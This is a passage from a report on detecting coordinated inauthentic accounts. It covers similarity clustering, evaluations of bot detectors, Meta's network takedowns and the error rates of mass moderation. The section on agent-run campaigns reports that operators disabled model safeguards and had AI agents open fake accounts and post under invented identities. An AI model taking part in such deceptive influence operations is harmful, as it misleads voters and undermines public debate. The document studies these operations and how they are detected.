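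4. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. For vectors a and b this is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b), where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the weighted vectors have the same proportions and 0 if the accounts have no page in common.
5. Draw a tie between two accounts if their similarity is high enough, and discard the weaker ties.
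6. Read off the clusters. A cluster consists of all the accounts that ties connect, either directly or through other accounts.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts. Half of them shared a big news story, so its weight (with logarithms to base 10) is log(1,000/500), or about 0.3. Only ten accounts shared each of the obscure pages X, Y and Z, so each of these has a weight of log(1,000/10), or 2. Three of the accounts have these counts:

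| Account | News story | Page X | Page Y | Page Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After weighting, K's vector is (0.9, 4, 2, 0) and L's is (0.9, 2, 2, 0). Their cosine similarity is (0.81 + 8 + 4) / (4.56 × 2.97), or 0.95. The other pairs come out very differently:

| Pair | Similarity from raw counts | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|
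| K and L | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| K and M | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| L and M | 0.75 | 0.07 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the raw counts would put all three accounts in one cluster, largely because they all shared the news story. After weighting, only K and L stay together. If a fourth account had a strong tie to L but not to K, it would still join their cluster.

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on 11,669 Twitter accounts that had discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organization in the Syrian civil war that was a target of disinformation. They used retweets as the trace and kept the strongest 0.5 percent of ties. One of the resulting clusters retweeted attacks on the White Helmets, and another retweeted messages of support. In data on the Hong Kong protests, they compared images and found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

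The method doesn't depend on the accounts being automated. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their five case studies, and in two of these most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. The method can therefore catch paid trolls, whom a bot detector would miss, but it may also have flagged sincere supporters of a cause.

### Acting in lockstep

Other detectors also use timing. CopyCatch looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly act in lockstep, such as by liking the same Facebook pages at about the same times. SynchroTrap allows looser synchronization and clusters accounts that take the same actions within the same time interval.

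*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) compares several such methods and explains the reasoning behind one. Many accounts may share the same page, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time unless something coordinates them.

A hypothetical example shows how much the repetition matters. Suppose each of 1,000 unrelated accounts has a 1 percent chance of retweeting any given post within ten seconds. Two particular accounts will both do so about once in 10,000 posts. Since 1,000 accounts form about 500,000 pairs, around 50 pairs will both retweet a single post that quickly by chance. A given pair has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so on three posts in a row, so even one such pair among the 500,000 would be remarkable.

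This calculation assumes that the accounts act independently. If two people have turned on alerts for the same singer, their chances of retweeting quickly are both much higher than 1 percent on the same posts.

### Results on the Rome and Amazon bots

Cresci and colleagues tested digital DNA on the Rome and Amazon bots, each group mixed with an equal number of genuine users. They also tested two earlier methods that cluster accounts, one by Ahmed and Abulaish and one by Miller and colleagues.

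| Method | Bots | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Rome | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.976 |
| Digital DNA | Amazon | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.929 |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | Rome | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | Amazon | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Miller and colleagues | Rome | 0.555 | 0.358 | 0.526 |
| Miller and colleagues | Amazon | 0.467 | 0.306 | 0.481 |

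Digital DNA was clearly very good at separating these accounts. On the Amazon set it flagged no genuine users at all.

Ahmed and Abulaish's method measures how similarly accounts use web links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, then divides the resulting graph into clusters. The original version failed, putting all the accounts in both test sets into a single cluster. Cresci and colleagues tried many settings without success, then replaced the clustering algorithm, after which the method worked well. They could see that this was an improvement because they already knew which accounts were bots, which an analyst studying an unknown population would not know.

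The poor results for Miller and colleagues' method show that clustering accounts isn't enough to detect bots. The method uses 126 features, 95 of which come from the text of tweets. The Rome bots mostly tweeted much the same things as people, so comparing accounts by their text did little to tell the two apart.

The tests were also rather favorable to group methods. Cresci and colleagues had identified the bots by comparing accounts with one another, so a method that looks for similar accounts partly repeats how they made the labels. There is other evidence for the Rome bots, because a marketing firm had run such accounts for the candidate. The genuine users had answered a researcher's question and had no particular connection to one another, so they were much easier to distinguish from the bots than members of a fan club would have been.

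Finally, half of the accounts were bots. Digital DNA wrongly flagged 18 of the 942 genuine users in the Rome set, a false positive rate of 1.9 percent. At the same error rates, precision would fall from 98 percent to about 34 percent in a population with 1 percent bots, though the error rates would probably change because the position of the steep drop depends on the mix of bots and genuine users. In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci and colleagues tested sets of 5,000 accounts with 1 to 10 percent bots. Performance declined as bots became rarer, but they still considered the method reliable.

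### Looking for rare campaigns in large crowds

Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*. They took accounts that Twitter had linked to campaigns by China, Iran and Russia and mixed them into everything they could collect on the same topics. The campaign accounts made up 0.05 to 0.3 percent of the total.

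The detector starts with five weak warning signs, such as an empty profile description, fewer than 100 tweets in all or an average of more than 100 tweets a day. It then looks for hashtags whose users have unusually many of these signs. Finally, it sorts the accounts, without using information about which ones Twitter had caught, into one large cluster of ordinary users and three small clusters that may be coordinated.

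Smith and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold goes from very strict to loose enough to catch every campaign account. Ranking the accounts at random would score the base rate. For comparison, they fitted a version of the model using the correct labels.

| Topic | Campaign accounts | Score at random | Without labels | With labels |
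|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.30% | 0.0030 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21% | 0.0021 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2020 US presidential debates | 0.05% | 0.00053 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.17% | 0.0017 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The result for Xinjiang is impressive, since warning signs alone scored only 0.41 there and hashtags alone 0.17. Even the result for Black Lives Matter is 76 times better than chance, which would save an analyst a great deal of reading. But its average precision is only 0.13, so most of the accounts on the analyst's list would be innocent, and nobody could use the list to suspend accounts automatically. The version with labels reached only 0.49 on the two harder topics, which suggests that the warning signs and hashtags were often too weak to separate the accounts, however one combined them.

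The clusters also varied considerably between runs of the program, so Smith and colleagues averaged 20 runs, or 40 for Black Lives Matter.

The researchers assumed that Twitter had caught every campaign on these topics. If the detector found accounts from a campaign Twitter had missed, they would have counted those accounts as mistakes, and the true precision would be higher than reported. Recall may be overstated, because it was measured only on accounts Twitter caught, and campaigns that escaped Twitter may be harder for other detectors to find too. Most evaluations in this field have the same limitation because they use the networks that platforms have removed and published.

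### How alike are unrelated accounts?

Pacheco and colleagues assume that genuine users are somewhat independent of one another, and they treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. Judging what is surprising requires a baseline for how similar accounts would be without coordination.

People who have never met may behave alike because they share an interest or are reacting to the same event. Fans of a band share the same video when it comes out. Reporters at a newspaper all post its big investigation on the morning it appears. Pacheco and colleagues mention the share buttons on news sites, which fill in the same message for everyone who presses them. It may be even harder to establish how much similarity to expect among unconnected AI agents that run on the same model.

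*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024, since updated to 2026) reviewed 125 papers and found no agreed statistical baseline in the field. Researchers typically chose the threshold for a suspicious tie arbitrarily, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. The time windows within which two actions counted as simultaneous ranged from one second to 11 days. Short windows find tightly synchronized accounts. Looser cooperation among people takes longer to show up, but widening the window to catch it also catches more coincidences.

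Pacheco and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of the strongest ties, such as the top 0.5 percent, so their method could flag accounts even in a dataset where nobody is coordinating. They reduced this risk by requiring a minimum level of activity and recommending that someone inspect the clusters by hand. They also suggested shuffling the data many times, so that accounts receive random retweets or images, and checking how often ties as strong as the real ones appear. This would rule out chance as an explanation for strong ties, but not common interests. Shuffling also removes the effect of common interests, so the ties within a fan club would still be much stronger than those in the shuffled data.

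### A control group for state campaigns

A better baseline for political campaigns is a group of ordinary accounts that discussed the same subjects at the same time. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, collected such control accounts for 26 campaigns that a platform had attributed to state actors. They listed the hashtags each campaign's accounts used on each day and found other accounts that used the same hashtags that day. They saved up to 100 of each control account's posts from that day, gathering more than 13 million posts from 303,000 accounts in all.

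Wang and colleagues reported that thirteen states were deliberately coordinating their campaigns with one another. Their study looked at how often one state's accounts interacted with another's, but had no control group. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) checked the claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, using control data for 26 campaigns.

Pantè and colleagues gave each account a suspiciousness score for its dealings with another state. For retweets, they multiplied the share of the account's retweets that went to that state's accounts by the ratio of those retweets to the posts the state's accounts had produced. For example, if 10 of an account's 100 retweets went to a state's accounts, and those accounts had produced 50 posts, the score is 10/100 × 10/50 = 0.02. They scored replies the same way. They also measured how similar accounts from different states were in their retweets,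 web links, hashtags and wording, and then tested whether the campaign accounts had higher values than the control accounts.

None of the 197 tests showed a statistically significant difference between the campaigns' interactions with each other and those of ordinary accounts discussing the same topics. Some pairs of campaigns looked as though they were working together because they interacted a good deal, such as the accounts attributed to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and those attributed to Qatar. The test for retweets between these campaigns gave a p-value of 0.49, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about half the time if there were no real difference.

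This test removes the evidence for the original claim, but it doesn't prove that no governments cooperated. It compares whole groups of accounts, so it could miss a handful that worked closely together. Any study of coordination could include the same comparison.

The control data have their own problems, which Seckin and colleagues describe. If a campaign used the hashtag #crypto, its control group may include a ring of cryptocurrency spammers. A detector that flagged the ring would be right, but the dataset would count the ring's accounts as false positives. Popular hashtags also attract unusually active accounts. And the data cover each campaign account's entire history, often several years, but usually only a short period for each control account. A detector might therefore learn to recognize differences in how the researchers collected the data, much as classifiers learned to recognize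 the earthquake tweets in the earlier bot datasets.

### Coordination that does no harm

Even with a perfect baseline, a detector would flag accounts that are coordinated but have done nothing wrong. When Pacheco and colleagues compared hashtags used on one day in October 2018, the largest cluster they found had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The app could post on its users' behalf, so at least some of the accounts may have belonged to people who chose to take part.

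Mannocci and colleagues describe how, in June 2020, many teenagers used TikTok to organize the mass reservation of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, which then had an embarrassing number of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because the teenagers hadn't used fake accounts or tried to mislead Facebook's users. The rally's organizers might well have called it harmful. Measuring how similar the accounts are can't resolve such disagreements.

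Researchers therefore usually find a coordinated group first and then look for signs of deception or harm. According to Mannocci and colleagues, researchers most often use a bot score as the sign of deception, which reintroduces the errors of single-account detectors. A common sign of harm is that the platform later suspended the accounts, but a platform can't use this sign while it is still deciding whether to suspend them.

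*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) identified no computational method for separating authentic from inauthentic coordination. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on harmful, inauthentic campaigns, and describe spontaneous, authentic and harmless coordination as completely unstudied. There is therefore little basis for estimating how often group detectors would flag harmless groups such as fan clubs.

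## What did platform takedowns of coordinated networks achieve?

A group detector finds accounts that behave alike, whether they belong to a fan club or a covert propaganda office, so someone at the platform still has to decide which groups to remove. In 2018 Facebook began announcing such removals under the heading of "coordinated inauthentic behavior." They are usually called takedowns because the platform removes a whole network at once. Meta says that removing the accounts piecemeal would make it easier for the people behind them to return.

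### Why Facebook judged behavior and not content

Facebook's 2018 rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" prohibited networks of accounts from misleading others about themselves, whether or not their posts were true. That December, Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in a short video what the term meant and how it differed from "fake news".

In 2019, Facebook said its main reason for not judging these campaigns by their content was that most of what they post isn't provably false and would be acceptable political discussion if it came from genuine people. For example, Mindful Being, a page Facebook removed in 2018, posted maxims about unlearning what we have learned. The company later added, as quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, that campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, while real people unwittingly share memes made by campaigns.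 A content filter would therefore catch many innocent people.

The rule also spared Facebook from deciding which political statements were true, but Facebook still had to decide what counted as coordinated and inauthentic. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), objected that both are "matters of degree" and that all sorts of actors would exploit the ambiguity. Facebook drew the line at fake accounts, which gave investigators something definite to look for but left out deceptive campaigns that used only real accounts.

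The operator's identity still affected the penalty. If a domestic group with no government ties used fake accounts, Facebook removed the accounts directly involved, both fake and real. If a foreign actor or a government was responsible, it removed everything the people and organizations behind the campaign had on the platform. Spammers who didn't rely mainly on fake accounts might get only a warning or a lower ranking.

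### A takedown from first tip to removal

In an early takedown on July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts and described how it had found them (Facebook, 2018).

1. The lead came from an older case. In 2017 Facebook had disabled accounts of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose staff had posed as Americans around the 2016 election. Investigators were following up thousands of leads, many of which went nowhere because the IRA had also dealt with genuine pages. But one of the disabled accounts had shared an event hosted by a page called Resisters.
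2. Investigators then found a technical link. An IRA account had once been an administrator of that page, for only seven minutes.
3. These two discoveries helped them find the rest of the network, which consisted of eight pages, 17 Facebook profiles and seven Instagram accounts. They had identified the first of these about two weeks before the removal.
4. Facebook gave its findings to US law enforcement, Congress, other technology companies and the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group at the Atlantic Council that studies online manipulation.
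5. It removed all 32 on the same morning and published figures and sample posts that day. The Digital Forensic Research Lab was to publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

The network had been running for up to 16 months. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of its pages, and four pages had nearly all of these followers. The other four pages had ten followers at most, and the Instagram accounts had none. The operators had spent about $11,000 on some 150 ads and created about 30 events. For the largest event, 1,400 people said they would attend.

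Facebook published its findings before it had finished investigating because the Resisters page was organizing a protest in Washington the following week against the Unite the Right rally. Administrators of five genuine pages had agreed to co-host the protest without knowing who ran Resisters. Facebook disabled the event and began notifying the 600 or more people who had said they would go. They had done nothing wrong, and many presumably still wanted to protest, but a rule about behavior doesn't protect real people who have joined something that a fake account started.

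### Who was behind the accounts?

Facebook didn't name anyone in the Resisters case. Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, explained the decision in the same announcement by going through four kinds of evidence:

- **Political motives.** An investigator can ask which government would benefit. Facebook declined to judge this publicly because it had no intelligence service to draw on.
- **Coordination with a known group.** Sharing secrets, such as stolen documents that nobody has published yet, is much stronger evidence than interacting in public. The seven-minute administrator was suggestive, but genuine political groups had also dealt with IRA content.
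- **Methods.** Some of the techniques matched the IRA's. However, Facebook and others had described those techniques publicly, so anyone could have copied them.
- **Technical forensics.** This means traces such as shared software, infrastructure or location. The IRA had sometimes used Russian internet addresses, and the new accounts hadn't. Their operators used VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and internet phone numbers, and paid other people to place their ads.

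Stamos pointed out that Facebook could remove the deceptive accounts without knowing who ran them.

When a platform named who was behind a network, outsiders could check only part of the evidence. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) describes how platforms and researchers divided the work during her time at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence campaigns between 2019 and 2024. The platforms could see internet addresses, login patterns and devices, but only on their own sites. The researchers lacked those signals but could follow a campaign across several platforms. Their findings sometimes supported the platform's account and sometimes didn't. Technical signals might show that a network was operating from China without showing that the Chinese government had ordered it.

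This arrangement also produced results awkward for the US government. The observatory and the company Graphika published a joint analysis of a covert campaign that *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling* (DiResta and Jurecic, 2025) attributes to the Pentagon.

### What the record shows

Facebook removed over 50 networks in the year to October 2019. Its *Threat Report Combating Influence Operations* reports over 150 removals since 2017 and lists governments, companies, politicians and fringe political groups among the operators. An independent tally, the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, counts 214 operations from April 2018 to the end of 2025, including some other kinds of threat. The 156 operations with known advertising budgets spent at least $22.7 million in total.

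Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) traces the networks it has removed to 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14). These networks targeted at least 135 countries, most often the United States. The counts depend on where investigators looked and what they found, so they don't measure how many campaigns there were.

The same report has nine case studies, mostly from the first half of 2026:

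| Origin | Main targets | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | France and West and Central Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Israel, for hire | Eight countries, including France and Togo | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and others | 48 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia | Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | none reported |
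| Russia | France and other Western countries | 24 | 200 | 200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Nine European countries and the US | 88 | none reported | 500 |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 41 | 64,600 | none reported |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran | United States | 35 | none reported | 79,400 |

Most of these networks were small, and their number of accounts was a poor predictor of their number of followers. The 88 accounts from Ukraine and Bulgaria had about 500 followers, while 35 Iranian accounts had almost 80,000. Some followers may be fake and others may never see the posts, so follower counts don't show how many people read them.

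Enforcement may partly explain why networks are small. The Stack quotes Facebook's explanation that blocking millions of fake accounts a day made large networks much harder to run and pushed operators from "wholesale to retail". If so, enforcement made operators work harder for each account but also left defenders with smaller groups to find.

### Networks that came back

Meta says that, in its experience, disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It describes individual cases of networks returning after a takedown but doesn't report how often this happens overall.

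The best-documented case is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates websites and runs large numbers of crude ads. Meta first reported it in 2022 and linked it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. It was still active in 2026, although it stopped suddenly in late January and returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary before the election there. By late May it was targeting France and Germany again, and the organizations behind it had set up separate campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States.

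Despite this persistence, the campaign achieved little on Meta's platforms. Meta says its systems usually blocked the Doppelganger ads before anyone saw them. One offshoot had 21 accounts and pages with about 1,300 followers. Meta argues that constant pressure forces operators to keep changing their methods, which lowers the quality of their work. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from Meta itself, and the campaign also ran on other sites.

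Operators can also replace accounts fairly easily. The network in France and Spain appears to have obtained some of its fake profiles from account farms. Meta separately found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan and believes someone was storing them so that they would look established when used. Closing an organization doesn't necessarily stop its staff from continuing this work. The IRA shut down in 2023, but one of the Russian networks in the table involved people investigators had previously suspected of ties to it.

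### Did the campaigns change anyone's mind?

Much of the evidence suggests that most of the campaigns platforms caught had little effect. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. It had linked three to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that the networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

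An analysis of the 2024 US election reproduced by the AI Incident Database likewise found that foreign campaigns achieved no measurable results. They used AI mainly to produce more material, often of low quality. According to the analysis, impact is hard to assess, and researchers may have missed the most capable operations.

Some networks were exceptions and had wider reach. The Insider describes a bot network that promoted Republican positions and drew 4.7 million views, with likes or comments on nearly half of its posts. The Resisters network got real people to sign up for events, which takes more effort than liking a post, though those people may have been willing to protest anyway.

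DiResta and Jurecic make a stronger argument for taking the campaigns seriously. Thousands of troll accounts gained large followings between 2015 and 2017, when platforms weren't looking for them, and later campaigns stayed small partly because platforms removed them early. If that is right, we can't tell from takedown data alone whether a network with 200 followers would have stayed small anyway or was removed before it could grow.

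Followers, likes and views measure attention. To find out whether a campaign changed opinions, researchers would have to compare people who saw its posts with similar people who didn't, preferably both before and after exposure. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research* describes a lack of basic knowledge about these operations' reach and their effect on individual behavior. The typical network caught early probably persuaded almost nobody, but that conclusion doesn't extend to large campaigns or undetected ones.

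### Who is left to check?

Several of the US bodies that did this work no longer exist. DiResta and Jurecic write that in December 2024 Congress let funding lapse for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. Early in 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put its staff working on foreign influence on leave. The intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center also closed, according to a CNN investigation cited by Alethea, a company that sells research on such threats. The Stanford Internet Observatory ended its election work under political pressure and while facing lawsuits.

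These bodies had contributed information that platforms didn't have. In 2024, for example, the Justice Department seized domains used by a Russian bot farm that had its own AI system, and the FBI and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands published how the system worked so that platforms could look for it.

Republican politicians and Musk accused the centers and researchers of censorship by proxy. DiResta is a party to this dispute because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that was one of the main targets. She responds that, according to the documents, the State Department's center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips about the 2020 election, the partnership passed nine on to platforms, and none included a request to censor anything. She and Jurecic concede that government agencies sometimes misidentified campaigns and that people sometimes exaggerated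 the threat. They think outside researchers were useful because they could catch such mistakes.

### The 200,000 accounts on X

In late August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted against AI data centers in the United States, complaining about electricity prices and strain on the grid. DiResta called the action X's first public takedown in years.

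TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) pointed out that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. X released no archive of the kind Twitter gave researchers in 2022. Darren Linvill of Clemson University could check X's claim only because his university keeps data on suspended accounts and X's screenshots happened to show an obscure hashtag.

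TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill's search of the hashtag found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story". He searched only one hashtag, so he may have missed some of the 200 accounts, but X has published nothing to suggest that the others got more engagement.

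Opposition to data centers was real and much larger than the campaign. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 percent of respondents opposed new data centers in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. January posts that nobody engaged with can hardly explain the increase. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, noted that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with an interest in building them. Even when a takedown is accurate, the platform's announcement can mislead the public if it gives the number of accounts but not the size of their audience.

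### What AI developers can see

Some of the posts that X displayed in August had already appeared in an OpenAI threat report in June. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asking for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI banned the accounts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that neither this campaign nor a related one about tariffs appears to have been effective.

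OpenAI published its first report of this kind in May 2024. It covered campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used OpenAI's tools to write comments, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and debug code (Michigan Public, 2024). Other developers have followed. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) cites a September 2026 Anthropic report that describes Iranian state propagandists using the company's model, Claude, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

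An AI developer can read the instructions behind a post, which may reveal a campaign's purpose and the operator's language before anything appears online. It usually can't see how many people read the result, so its evidence complements what a social network can see. OpenAI's information led Meta to one of the Russian networks in the table above, which had invented a research institute and staffed it with AI-generated analysts. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes another investigation, which began with a tip from Google's analysts and found links to activity that OpenAI and Microsoft had already reported.

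This source of detection does not cover open-weight models run on private machines. Anyone can download and run a model this way, and its developer can then neither read the prompts nor cut off access.

### Campaigns run by agents

Operators have started to use that gap. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns with agents built on open Chinese models. In the version ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers say that hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts. The officials called it one of the first times that agents on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model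 from doing this.

The people who described the campaigns also called them crude. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies. One of these companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), its co-founder told the Times that the work was defensive research. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents weren't very successful at boosting engagement. The US official differed on one detail, saying the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves.

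The Iranian campaign's accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians. The campaign is almost certainly the last network in Meta's table. Meta reported some AI-generated content in that network but no agents, and wrote in the same report that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI extensively at scale. The claim that agents ran the Iranian accounts from start to finish therefore rests mostly on sources the Times didn't name. Meta did find heavy automation in the Israeli network in its table, which used an AI company's interface to generate comments that fitted each post and sent them out from clusters of fake accounts.

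All the networks in Meta's report used generative AI in some way, yet Meta says it found them through behavior, technical traces and links between accounts. Meta concludes that these methods remain effective against AI-enabled campaigns. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that AI didn't hide these networks, since any network that stayed hidden would be missing from the report.

### What a takedown depends on

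Even when agents wrote the posts and opened the accounts, these were otherwise ordinary influence campaigns. A hidden operator ran the accounts, the accounts posed as people they weren't, and they shared enough traces for investigators to group them. Takedowns depend on these conditions, and an agent network may not meet them.

In the Resisters case, a seven-minute link to an IRA account was a valuable lead because the unidentified operators had worked hard to hide who they were. A company that runs a fleet of AI agents already knows that it operates every one of them. If some of them start doing damage together, there may be no outside party to expose and no one who planned it.

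Facebook's 2018 policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) also applied only to networks that used false identities, and Facebook deliberately wrote it to ignore content. It would not cover agents that truthfully say what they are and who owns them on a forum for agents, and then agree to do something harmful.

Finally, shared traces are useful evidence only if unrelated accounts seldom have them. Two unrelated accounts are unlikely to have had the same IRA employee as an administrator. But thousands of unrelated owners may run agents on the same model, with the same software and through the same hosting company. An investigator who grouped accounts by those traces would mostly find customers of the same suppliers.

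## What did moderating billions of accounts teach about errors and costs?

The nine networks in Meta's latest case studies together had fewer than 1,700 accounts, pages and groups. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook removed 1.1 billion fake accounts, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. Investigators could have examined only a small fraction of these. Platforms handle abuse on this scale with a series of mostly automatic filters.

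### The layers, from sign-up to appeal

Large platforms use roughly the same layers in roughly the same order:

1. Checks at sign-up. A new user may have to solve a puzzle, confirm an email address or enter a code sent to a phone. Facebook blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and detects millions more accounts after they open, often within minutes (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes both).
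2. Rate limits. These cap how many messages an account can send, or how many groups it can join, in a given time. They don't identify anyone, but they force a spammer who wants to send a million messages to run many accounts.
3. Automated classifiers. These score posts, ads and accounts. Meta holds new ads for 24 hours while software checks the images, the text and the page each ad links to. It also monitors how advertisers behave.
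4. Human review. People judge cases that the software can't settle, along with some of what users report.
5. Graded penalties. A platform can show a post to fewer people, remove it, restrict the account for a while or suspend it. Mild penalties do less damage when they are mistaken, so a platform can apply them on weaker evidence.
6. Appeals. Users can contest most of Meta's decisions, except where there are extreme safety concerns. A few cases go on to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that also makes recommendations.

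Each layer handles fewer cases than the one before and costs more per case. Mistakes in the first layer are the hardest to notice, because people the software rejects at sign-up have no account to appeal from. The last layer doesn't always involve a person. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that appeals often led only to more AI. If the second system resembles the first, it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

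### Why removal counts say little about success

In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) gives these figures for Facebook worldwide:

| Quarter | Fake accounts acted against | Estimated share of daily active people |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 692 million | 4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% |

Removals rose by more than half, but fake accounts still became more common. Attackers may have opened many more accounts that autumn. Detection may also have improved, but we can't tell that from the number of removals. That number leaves out the attempts that Facebook blocks at sign-up, so a better sign-up check would lower it. It also includes some fairly innocent accounts, such as personal profiles that people made for their pets.

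Of the 1.1 billion fake accounts Facebook removed, Meta found 99.9 percent before anyone reported them. This percentage isn't recall, because it leaves out the fake accounts that nobody noticed. A platform that found and removed 999 fake accounts itself and one more after a report would also score 99.9 percent, even if it had missed another million.

The same problem affects the figures for scam ads. Meta removed over 159 million of them in 2025, 92 percent before anyone reported them. Yet in December 2026 the EU preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about such ads, and called for better checks on advertisers and easier reporting (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Meta's figures and the EU's finding can both be right, because the number of removals doesn't show how many scam ads got through.

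### Estimating what the filters missed

A platform can estimate how many scams it missed by labeling a random sample of the posts that are still up. Suppose it has correctly removed 80,000 scam posts, and ten million posts remain. Reviewers check 10,000 of these at random and find 20 scams, or 0.2 percent. That suggests about 20,000 scams remain, so the platform removed 80,000 out of about 100,000, a recall of about 80 percent.

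The estimate is based on only twenty scams, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 12,000 to 31,000 missed scams. That range corresponds to recall between 72 and 87 percent. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many labels.

Meta publishes estimates of this kind and calls them prevalence. They avoid the main fault of removal counts, but they depend on the people doing the labeling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training that helped reviewers label violations more accurately. In late 2025 the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta again attributed the rise to changes in how reviewers worked.

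In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help with measurement from the next report onward. The next report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year, showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but the change in measuring tools may explain part of it.

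Fake accounts are harder to measure by sampling than nudity because a reviewer may not recognize a fake, just as the paid workers missed most of the social spambots. If Meta's reviewers judge sampled accounts in a similar way, the 5 percent estimate leaves out the most convincing fakes.

### How a small error rate becomes millions of mistakes

Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of the "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. To see what this could mean, take 300 billion pieces and an error rate right at the limit:

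- 0.1 percent of 300 billion is 300 million wrongful removals a quarter, or about 3.3 million a day.
- If one person in ten appeals, that makes 330,000 justified appeals a day.
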